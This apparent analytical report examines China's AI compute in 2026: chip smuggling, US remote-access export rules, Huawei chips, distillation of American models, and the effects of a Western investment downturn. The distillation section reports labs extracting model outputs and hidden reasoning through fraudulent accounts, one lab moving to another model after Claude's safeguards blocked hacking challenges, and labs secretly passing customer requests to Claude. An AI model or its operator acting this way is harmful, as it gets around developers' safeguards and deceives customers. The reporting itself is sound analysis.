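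Trade records also suggest a large flow of servers from Malaysia to China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Nvidia doesn't service or support smuggled chips, and their supply has tightened during 2026. In March American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In late November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had leased Nvidia chips to Chinese firms, to its Entity List, so suppliers now need a licence to ship it controlled goods, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. One Chinese trader expected the remaining stock to run out within two or three months, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million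 in China*. This forecast may be exaggerated, because traders gain when buyers expect a shortage.

Researchers have also found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models that suggest their developers trained them on Blackwell chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. The labs could rent Blackwell chips abroad until November, so this doesn't prove they used smuggled hardware.

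### Data centres rented abroad

Since 2023, the US has required a licence to sell advanced chips to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, wherever they are. BIS confirmed this on 31 May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But a Chinese lab could still rent time on servers owned by a foreign company.

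Nobody knows exactly how much compute Chinese firms rent this way. Remote data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere have supplied about 24% of China's AI compute, according to unnamed research cited in Indian Defense News' *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026). If the other 76% is the 2.6 million H100-equivalents that Epoch counts, Chinese firms rent roughly another 800,000. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that closing this route could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That is a third or more of what Rhodium expects Chinese companies to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. Rented compute therefore seems to account for a larger share of the growth in China's compute than of its existing stock.

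BIS released its remote access rule on 16 November 2026, effective 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or other restricted countries. The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is enough for experiments but far too little to train a frontier model.

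Companies can't avoid the limit by splitting work between linked data centres or renting through an intermediary, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner later starts renting them to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). But the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, so ByteDance could keep renting chips to recommend videos to TikTok users.

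The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although American buyers are exempt if they file monthly reports. BIS will judge applications for data centres with Chinese customers case by case. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS is taking comments until January and could still change the terms.

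By 26 November, before the deadline, Nvidia had told server makers such as Dell and Supermicro not to ship orders to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report carried in CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. It is unclear how long the halt will last. Some bankers stopped providing about $500 million of credit for a Singapore company's project to supply ByteDance, and ByteDance may drop the deal. One cloud executive said nobody knew how to apply for the new licence.

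Zhipu has reportedly postponed its new models, the clearest effect on a lab so far. Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push* reports that Zhipu has also completed a data centre designed for Chinese processors. This may eventually replace some of the computing power it lost. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

### Domestic chips and DeepSeek's Huawei cluster

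Huawei sells Ascend AI chips, which SMIC manufactures. Alibaba's T-Head unit and the start-up Enflame also sell AI chips. American controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so SMIC makes Huawei's chips with processes at least a generation behind those used for Nvidia's. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. A processor can't do useful AI work without enough of this memory.

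Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300 chips this year, against 6.89 million for the United States. The B300 is the strongest of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia cost $6.4 billion and holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

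DeepSeek plans a cluster of similar size, with at least 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg article summarised in Mint's *China's Nvidia alternative?*. Neither company has confirmed the plan. Each chip performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Hardwareluxx's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*, about half as many as an H100. The cluster would match roughly 80,000 H100s, or 3% of the computing power Chinese companies owned in June. Huawei can make only a few hundred thousand 950DTs this year and has other customers, so filling the order could take more than a year.

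DeepSeek intends to use these chips only to run its models, even though Huawei designed the 950DT for training as well. Running a model is easier to move to new hardware because the work splits into many separate requests. In pre-training, thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, so one faulty chip or weak software can delay the whole run. Training of an earlier DeepSeek model fell behind schedule because it used Huawei chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that developers also prefer Western chips for training partly because the software for Chinese chips is weaker.

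Other developers have got further with domestic hardware. A team led by Huawei post-trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek model on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, as James (2026) reported in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. This is an advance, but post-training on 1,000 chips is a much smaller job than pre-training on tens of thousands. A better test is Meituan, the Chinese delivery company, which said in June that it had trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. So Chinese companies can train large models without Nvidia, though they probably need more time and engineers.

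### What a $3 million server does to a budget

In November, sellers priced an eight-chip B300 server at nearly $3 million, about five times what it cost in China in late 2025. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* gives Reuters' figures for the server's price, and Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* gives the Financial Times'. Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* gives the Washington Post's, and Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026) gives the South China Morning Post's.

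| When | Original report | Price in China | Price in the United States | Markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Reuters | 4 million yuan (about $0.6 million) | about $500,000 | 1.2 times |
| April 2026 | Reuters | $1 million | $550,000 | 1.8 times |
| June 2026 | Financial Times | $1.1 million | about $400,000 | 2.8 times |
| November 2026 | New York Times | nearly $3 million | about $375,000 (implied) | 8 times |
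| Late November 2026 | Washington Post | $3 million to $3.4 million | $500,000 to $600,000 | 5 to 6 times |
| Early December 2026 | South China Morning Post | about $3 million | $770,000 to $1.2 million | 2.5 to 4 times |

The autumn reports give the same Chinese price, $3 million per server, but different American prices. A markup of eight times implies an American price under $400,000. The more commonly quoted American price is $550,000, so the markup is probably closer to five or six times. Some Chinese listings may also be scams.

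Extra money helps one Chinese lab outbid another for chips, but it does much less to increase the country's total supply. Although high prices attract more smugglers, the supply depends mostly on how many servers get past American enforcement. If every lab raised twice as much money, much of the extra would go to chip traders through higher prices.

The November rule has widened the difference between the two markets. Operators in Southeast Asia have begun selling B300 systems to reduce their exposure to Chinese customers, creating a temporary surplus outside China. The hourly rent for a B300 in the United States fell about 7% between October and late November, while Chinese rents have risen nearly 10% since mid-November.

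### Can domestic chips and cheap electricity close the gap?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that China's abundant green energy would let its AI companies make do with a larger number of less efficient chips, according to Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China*. Huang lobbied to sell more chips to China and gains if Washington decides that its export controls don't work. But his argument has some merit, because a country with spare power can build large data centres with inefficient chips.

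Cheap electricity saves relatively little money. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, before cooling, which costs about $1,100 a year at an assumed price of 6 US cents per kilowatt-hour. The data centre cost about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, or nearly $16,000 a year if it lasts five years. Free electricity would cut the combined cost by only about 7%. Power matters more when a country can't connect new data centres to the grid, which some observers expect to slow American companies eventually. One contributor to *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a LessWrong discussion, thinks China could overtake the United States in compute after 2030 if it also learns to build its own advanced chipmaking machines.

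American restrictions also help Chinese chipmakers by guaranteeing them customers. China's technology giants are moving much of their 2027 chip budgets to Huawei, Enflame and T-Head because they can't buy from Nvidia, according to Freedom Bunker. The orders give the chipmakers revenue to expand and engineers a reason to fix the software.

The main reason to doubt a quick catch-up is China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In its analysis of Huawei's prospects to 2030, Epoch projects that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 but only 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine, because Huawei can't use the newest manufacturing processes. Multiplied together, the 2028 figures give Nvidia a lead of about 99 times, so Epoch thinks Huawei's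 output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by then if it can't get foreign memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as its domestic supply, it would reach only about 11%. Huawei hopes to get around the manufacturing limit by stacking circuits vertically, but the first Ascend chip to use this technique is not due until 2030.

These forecasts compare Huawei with Nvidia, whose customers include nearly every AI company outside China. Chinese labs could keep improving their models with far less computing power than Nvidia supplies, provided that the chips go to the right companies. Even so, supply is tight. Liang thought DeepSeek would need 200,000 Huawei chips to train one model on the American scale, which could be most of Huawei's 950DT output for 2026.

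## How much does Chinese progress depend on American models?

A lab that is short of chips can partly make up for the shortage by learning from a better-equipped competitor. Chinese labs train on the outputs of American models (distillation), read American papers and study American products. They also know which expensive ideas are worth trying because American labs have already tested them. If a downturn stalled the American labs, they would produce fewer new outputs, papers and results, but Chinese labs could still use everything already released.

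### What a weaker model can learn from a stronger one

In distillation, a developer sends prompts to a strong model and trains a weaker one on the answers. American companies do this with their own models. Google makes its cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini ones, as Toner (2026) told the US Senate. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes four uses for a teacher model in training a student model. The teacher can write practice problems with solutions, supply its step-by-step reasoning, clean up training data, or grade the student's attempts. Grading is most valuable where answers are hard to check. A simple program can check a sum, but judging whether the student has correctly rewritten a large program in another language takes a strong model. Because the American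 company's servers produce the answers, the Chinese lab also has more chips for other things.

A lab that uses distillation still has to pre-train a large base model itself, and a base that is too small can't absorb all of the teacher's knowledge. The teacher's answers also contain little information about its internal design or how to run it cheaply. A student that only imitates its teacher will tend to stop near the teacher's level. If the teacher instead grades the student's own attempts, the student may find solutions that the teacher would not have produced.

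Distillation also can't easily transfer skills that the original model refuses to demonstrate. scaling01 uses this as a rough test. American models decline many hacking requests, so a Chinese model that relied on distilling them should be worse at hacking than at ordinary coding. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 fits this prediction. It came close to Claude Opus 4.8 on many of Zhipu's own coding tests, but only matched the older Opus 4.5 in the British government's simulated network attacks. However, a lab that put more effort into coding than hacking would show the same pattern without distillation.

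### The accusations and their evidence

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models in a memo to US lawmakers on 12 February 2026, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said that data attached to the requests led to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that the timing of MiniMax's requests fitted its published product plans. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check this evidence.

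CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that sixteen million exchanges come to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used only about 6.4 billion tokens in the stage of R1's training where the model learned by imitation. CNAS concludes that even a third of the tokens from the exchanges would far exceed that amount. But the three labs did not take equal shares. MiniMax accounted for 13 million exchanges and DeepSeek for 150,000, or about 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens on Lambert's estimate. The February figures therefore suggest heavy use by MiniMax and fairly light use by DeepSeek.

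The numbers were much larger by September, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered five more campaigns in detail.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
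| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

Not all of these exchanges became training examples. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some customer requests to Claude and returned its answers without telling the customers. Moonshot allegedly did this almost 300,000 times in ten days. If so, some people were unknowingly judging Kimi by Claude's answers. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude as a research assistant, for example to help build training environments for its models.

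Anthropic's account of GLM-5.3 gives the clearest link between a distillation campaign and a result. Before releasing the model in August, Zhipu allegedly wrote hacking challenges based on public lists of software flaws and had another American lab's best model solve them. It had tried Claude Fable 5 first but gave up because of its safeguards. GLM-5.3 then became the best open-weight model on Epoch's hacking index. This suggests that distillation can quickly strengthen a chosen skill, though Zhipu's own challenges may also have contributed.

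OpenAI's evidence against Moonshot is weaker. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes attempts since early July to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI counted 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users and linked the core of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. But it did not know whether one group was behind all of the activity, and said the attempts were not necessarily successful, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. The busiest days were 24 and 25 July, a week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, so the requests made on those days can't explain K3's scores.

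The US government has gone further than the companies. On 23 April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mostly China-based groups of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reported that a State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA added Alibaba, Zhipu and StepFun, another Chinese start-up, to the list and said the Chinese government was probably aware, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

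The three agencies said distillation was at the core of these firms' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. Anthropic makes the weaker claim that recent Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, called the gains "substantial" but said the company could not measure them precisely, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Anthropic competes with these labs and supports the export controls that it says distillation undermines.

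### What the Chinese side denies

PC Gamer reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's claim "pure slander". China's commerce ministry says the country's AI development is entirely homegrown, according to The Daily Upside's *China’s AI Bubble Rapidly Loses Air*. That can't be literally true, because nearly every large language model, Chinese or American, builds on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017.

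Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) defends distillation as a widely accepted industry technique and treats the crackdown as political. But Wang Xiang, a researcher at the same university, has said that Chinese AI companies must stop relying on "shortcuts", which CNAS reads as an admission.

Moonshot has given a more specific answer, saying that K3's leap came mainly from original work on the model's architecture and that K3 does not copy existing models, according to the Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026). Moonshot and Anthropic could both be largely right. Architecture determines how much a lab gets out of its chips, while distillation supplies examples to train on, so a lab could design its own architecture and still train on examples from another lab's model.

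CNAS argues that companies in such a competitive market would not run campaigns on this scale if distillation didn't help them. That is good evidence that the labs find it useful, but it doesn't show how much they would lose without it. Measuring that would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders don't have the base model or the data.

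### The quiet autumn of 2026

Events in the autumn came close to testing how much Chinese progress depends on American models. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June with filters that detected distillation attempts and questions about building frontier models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the South China Morning Post that Chinese developers might now find it "nearly impossible" to use Anthropic's latest model to speed up their own work. OpenAI tightened its protections after the July campaign. On 12 October Anthropic said that, because of new safeguards, distillers were obtaining 90% to 99% less of Claude's reasoning, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

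佘 writes that Chinese labs released only lighter "Flash" models after late July, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released one flagship after another. This overlooks GLM-5.3, which tied with K3 on the Artificial Analysis index in August, so the gap in flagship releases lasted about two months. Many people in China took the gap as a sign that the accusations were true. On 23 October, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and gained 11 points on the same index. 佘 considers this gain, made with the defences in place, the clearest counterexample to the idea that Chinese labs depend on distillation.

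The dates make K3.1 Pro a weak counterexample. It is K3 with further training, and Moonshot had allegedly collected 23 million exchanges between May and July, which it could have used in the autumn whatever Anthropic did in October. The new model improved most at coding and at tasks with many steps, which were among the skills Anthropic had accused Moonshot in February of targeting. But customers pay for those skills, so Moonshot had reason to work on them anyway.

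The quiet months are weak evidence too. Moonshot, which along with DeepSeek is most often accused of distillation, barely changed its pace. K3 came out 87 days after K2.6, and K3.1 Pro followed 99 days later. Chinese progress seemed to stand still largely because of the other Chinese labs and the burst of American releases.

Chips also became scarcer and more expensive in the same months, which would have slowed training whether or not a lab was distilling. The American rule on renting chips abroad came too late to explain the autumn gap, but it will make the coming months just as hard to interpret. Zhipu is short of chips, while Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is struggling with the new defences against distillation. If Chinese releases are weak this winter, either the chip shortage or the defences could explain it.

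### Inventions of their own

Chinese labs have also published methods that they could not have gained through distillation, because a model's answers don't reveal how its developer trained it. According to 佘, Moonshot's list of methods for K3 includes a hybrid form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each word to the words before it. Ordinary attention compares every token with every earlier token, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. Linear attention keeps a running summary instead, so doubling the length only doubles the work. The summary loses some detail, so a hybrid model uses both kinds.

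K3's optimizer, the rule that adjusts the parameters during training, combines borrowed and original work. It is based on Muon, which the American researcher Keller Jordan and collaborators published in 2024. Moonshot adapted Muon to very large models and added a limit that keeps long training runs from becoming unstable.

DeepSeek's best-known training method is group relative policy optimization, which it published in 2024. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer receives a score r. The method then compares each score with the group's average μ and spread σ:

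advantage = (r − μ) / σ

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right, with right answers scoring 1 and wrong ones 0. Then μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Older methods needed a second model to estimate how good an answer should be. DeepSeek's method uses the group average instead, which saves computing power and memory.

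American developers also use Chinese models, including for distillation. The founder of Cursor, a US maker of coding software, called Moonshot's K2.5 the strongest base model in the company's tests, according to 佘. Thinking Machines, an American AI lab, used K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

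The value of knowing that something can be done is harder to estimate. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but kept most of the method secret. Four months later DeepSeek released R1 and published a recipe for training it. OpenAI has suspected DeepSeek of distillation since early 2025, and how much R1 relied on OpenAI's outputs remains in dispute. But o1 had at least shown that this kind of training was worth the money. scaling01 gives this as one reason Chinese labs have been able to catch up, alongside distillation, training aimed at public tests and luck. Avoiding a failed training run is a big advantage for a lab that can afford only one or two large ones.

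### If the American frontier stopped moving

If American labs stopped releasing better models, Chinese labs might catch up and then slow down, since they would have no stronger models to learn from and no one ahead of them to show which experiments work. Or they might continue at roughly their own pace, using their own methods.

A simple model shows why today's lag can't tell us which is right. Let a Chinese lab gain g points of ability a year from its own work, plus k points a year for every point by which it trails. The second part stands for everything it borrows. If the gap is G, the lab's yearly gain is

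g + k × G.

If the American frontier rises by f points a year, the gap settles at G = (f − g) / k, where both sides improve equally fast. Many combinations of g and k give the same gap. The numbers below are invented, though 16 points a year is close to the recent pace of some leading labs on Epoch's index.

| Illustrative case | Own progress, g | Borrowing rate, k | Gap while the US gains 16 points a year | Time to catch up after a US stall | Progress after that |
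|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly independent | 12 | 0.5 | 8 points, or 6 months | about 7 months | 12 points a year |
| Mostly dependent | 4 | 1.5 | 8 points, or 6 months | about 11 months | 4 points a year |

The two labs look identical before the stall, since both trail by six months and gain 16 points a year. Afterwards, one continues at three-quarters of that speed and the other at a quarter.

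The prediction of a slowdown assumes that g is small. There is some evidence for this, because no Chinese model has led Epoch's index since 2023, and scaling01 pointed out in July that Chinese models had produced no scientific breakthroughs. But a lab that has always had someone to follow has had little reason to risk leading, so its record may understate what it could do. The prediction of steady progress assumes that g is large and stays large. I think it is well above zero, based on the methods Moonshot and DeepSeek have published, and Chinese labs now have good research tools of their own. For example, K3 is level with Fable 5 at writing fast code for AI chips, which speeds up experiments. But g also depends on chips and money, and a Western downturn could affect both.

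A real stall would probably be less complete than the one in the model, because American labs have stronger models than the ones they sell and universities would keep publishing. The two cases would also be hard to tell apart at first, because seven months after the stall the dependent lab would be less than two points behind the independent one, which is within the margin of error of K3's score on Epoch's index.

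## How would a Western investment downturn reach China?

Chinese labs depend on the West in other ways besides learning from American models. A Western investment downturn could also affect them through share prices, trade, the supply of chips and decisions in Washington, and some of these effects would help them.

By early December 2026 AI share prices had fallen a long way, but spending was still rising. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capex in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 as a whole.

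### How the West was paying for AI in December 2026

The largest cloud companies have nearly run out of spare cash. A London equity research firm expects capex to take almost all of their operating cash flow this year (Saxena, 2026, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*). This spring, Alphabet, Google's parent, had its first quarter of negative free cash flow in 22 years as a public company. It burned another $9.1 billion in the third quarter and still plans a significant increase in capex for 2027 (Cai and Sriram, 2026, *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens*). Microsoft's free cash flow, by contrast, was still positive and higher than analysts expected.

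Borrowing makes up much of the difference. The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is more than double last year's total and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The sector now borrows more in a year than most governments, including Britain's, as Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

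The Bank puts the hyperscalers' total exposure, including commitments off their balance sheets, at more than $4 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026). Some suppliers also support their customers. Nvidia, for example, backstops other companies in the AI supply chain, so if one of them failed, Nvidia could lose a customer and also have to pay that customer's debts.

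The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one area is becoming more likely to spread to others. Trouble had not spread far by then, but some private credit funds, which lend directly to companies, had become choosier about which data centres they would finance.

Anthropic went public in the middle of the sell-off. On 19 November it completed the largest initial share sale on record, about $81 billion at $83 a share, the Associated Press reported. The price reached $115 on the first day, according to WSB Radio's *Asian stocks mostly decline as AI shares tumble*, and fell to just under $75 six days after the sale, according to The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026). By 1 December it was back at $110.76, according to The Business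 Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). Anthropic keeps whatever it received in the sale, so a low share price would hurt it only when it next needed to raise money.

OpenAI still depends on private investors. In November they valued it at $1.25 trillion, about 25 times its annualised September revenue, according to Global Times' *As ‘AI bubble’ debate heats up, what’s the impact on China?* (2026). The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI was behind its fourth-quarter revenue targets. On 4 December the chip-rental company CoreWeave fell 12% and Nvidia about 8%, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

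The Irish Times reported that Derek Halpenny of the Japanese bank MUFG thinks the real problem is interest rates, which make investors doubt that companies can keep financing the expansion this way. The US government was paying about 5% to borrow for ten years in early December, and companies generally pay more than that.

### Three cases, and a slowdown by choice

A downturn could take three forms, and more than one could happen at once.

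In the flat case, American spending on data centres stays near $800 billion a year. Investors put in less, but the big companies make up the difference from their own income. Analysts at the bank UBS estimate that construction pauses could put about 30% of the American data-centre capacity expected in 2028 at risk, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

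In the halving case, spending falls to about $400 billion a year. This would be a severe shock to Nvidia and its suppliers, but it would not end the expansion. Half of the four largest companies' 2026 budgets would be about $365 billion, still more than the roughly $250 billion that Fitzgerald's figures imply they spent in 2024.

In the lab-failure case, OpenAI, Anthropic or another major lab runs out of money and merges, sells itself or closes. Its models would probably survive under a new owner. Computer Weekly's *What happens if Silicon Valley's AI investment bubble bursts?* (2025) predicted that American labs in a crash would turn to their own government and the Gulf monarchies. The Gulf has the money for a rescue, as MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, closed a $49 billion fund in July 2026. *The AI Race Beyond Chips* (Yu, 2026) argues that state funds like this can wait much longer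 for a return than private ones. But $49 billion is about 6% of a year's American spending, so the fund could save a lab but not sustain the boom.

A deliberate slowdown for safety would also make American models improve more slowly, but labs would keep their chips, staff and customers, all of which they may lose if they run out of money, and could speed up again within weeks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for American labs to pace their work. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, quotes his condition that they should not slow down by more than their lead over China. Investors in a downturn wouldn't stop selling to protect that lead. A deliberate slowdown could also cause a downturn if investors responded by selling their shares.

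### Eight channels to China

The table gives rough judgements for the halving case.

| Channel | Effect on Chinese labs | Likely size if American spending halves |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign money in Chinese AI | Harmful | Small, except for companies that borrow abroad |
| Share prices moving together | Harmful | Large for independent labs, smaller for big companies |
| Exports and household income | Harmful | Moderate, and spread over a year or more |
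| Sales to Western users | Mostly helpful | Small in revenue, larger in market share |
| Chip and memory prices | Helpful | Small to moderate |
| Surplus chips and data centres | Helpful | Small by legal routes, uncertain through smuggling |
| Staff returning to China | Helpful | Small, unless a major American lab fails |
| New American restrictions | Harmful | Possibly the largest of all |

Foreign investors own little of DeepSeek, and state-linked investors supply most of the money in Chinese private equity. The big companies have closer ties to foreign investors. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a count of 286 Chinese companies listed on American exchanges, including Alibaba and Baidu. But a fall in their share prices wouldn't take cash from them unless they were selling shares.

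Loans from abroad matter more. ByteDance's reported $29.6 billion loan in September equals about a fifth of this year's expected Chinese AI capex. Banks that lost money on American data centres might lend less to Chinese companies or charge them more. Mainland banks could lend instead, but ByteDance would still need foreign currency to rent or build data centres overseas.

Chinese AI shares don't always move with American ones. The STAR 50, an index of large technology companies in Shanghai, lost about 40% between the summer and late October, while American shares rose to a record. In November both markets fell. On Friday 20 November, Zhipu lost 7.2% and MiniMax 10.8% in Hong Kong, according to City News Service's *Global Tech Selloff Snares Chinese Stocks Amid Doubts About the AI Boom*. Miao Yanliang, an analyst at Citic Securities, blamed weak investor sentiment in China, made worse by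 weak technology shares abroad.

China still seems less exposed than its neighbours. On 25 November, after another bad day on Wall Street, share prices fell about 6% in South Korea and 5% in Taiwan, whose companies make much of the hardware for American data centres. They fell 1.5% in Shanghai and 0.3% in Hong Kong, WSB Radio reported.

A downturn would hurt labs when they next sold shares. At half the valuation, DeepSeek's second round would have raised about 53 billion yuan for the same stake, instead of 105.5 billion. The stock market is also unusually dependent on AI. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI-related companies account for 42% of the value and 57% of the trading of mainland shares and Hong Kong-listed shares in mainland companies, according to CNA's *Has China's AI bubble burst?*. If investors lost interest in AI, few other parts of the market would be big enough to keep it steady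 while a lab tried to list.

**Exports and household income.** China relies on foreign customers because its own consumers spend cautiously. The IMF's April *World Economic Outlook* (2026) found that strong exports had offset weak demand at home in late 2025. China's trade surplus that year was a record of nearly $1.2 trillion. The IMF had warned in January that disappointment with AI could reduce investment, share prices and household wealth. Americans who lost wealth would buy fewer Chinese goods, Chinese factories would cut pay or jobs, and Chinese families would spend less on the shopping and entertainment apps whose revenue funds data centres.

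This would take time, and the first effects would be modest. If Tencent's advertising revenue fell by 10%, it would lose about 4.4 billion yuan a quarter, less than a tenth of its second-quarter capex. A long recession would do much more damage, especially at Alibaba, where a price war has already cut online shopping profits. Tariffs may reduce Chinese exports even without a downturn. President Trump announced new ones on China and other trading partners on 25 November.

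**Sales to Western users.** A downturn would give Western customers who need to save money a reason to try Chinese models. Some already use them because they are cheap. Airbnb's chief executive said in 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Chatham House's *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* (2025). At that time, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking cost $2.50 per million output tokens, compared with $15 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

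Because their models are open, Chinese labs would earn little from most of these new users. Some existing customers are Western start-ups that might go bankrupt. Even if a downturn doubled the revenue of every Chinese model, that would cover only about 15% of this year's Chinese capex. The labs also have too few chips to serve many more people.

American data centres compete with Chinese ones for memory, so lower American demand should make memory cheaper. Huawei raised its quotes for the Ascend 950DT by 20% to 50% within two months this year, and Cambricon raised the price of its next processor by 20% to 30%, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Bubble 'Bursting' in China's Stock Market* (2026). Both were responding to the rising cost of high-bandwidth memory. A slump could reverse some of these increases, though it would also reduce the profits that Chinese memory makers need to expand.

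The price of smuggled Nvidia servers would change much less, because most of it is markup. If the American price of an eight-chip B300 server halved from $550,000 to $275,000, and the whole saving reached Chinese buyers, the smuggled price of $3 million would fall by only 9%.

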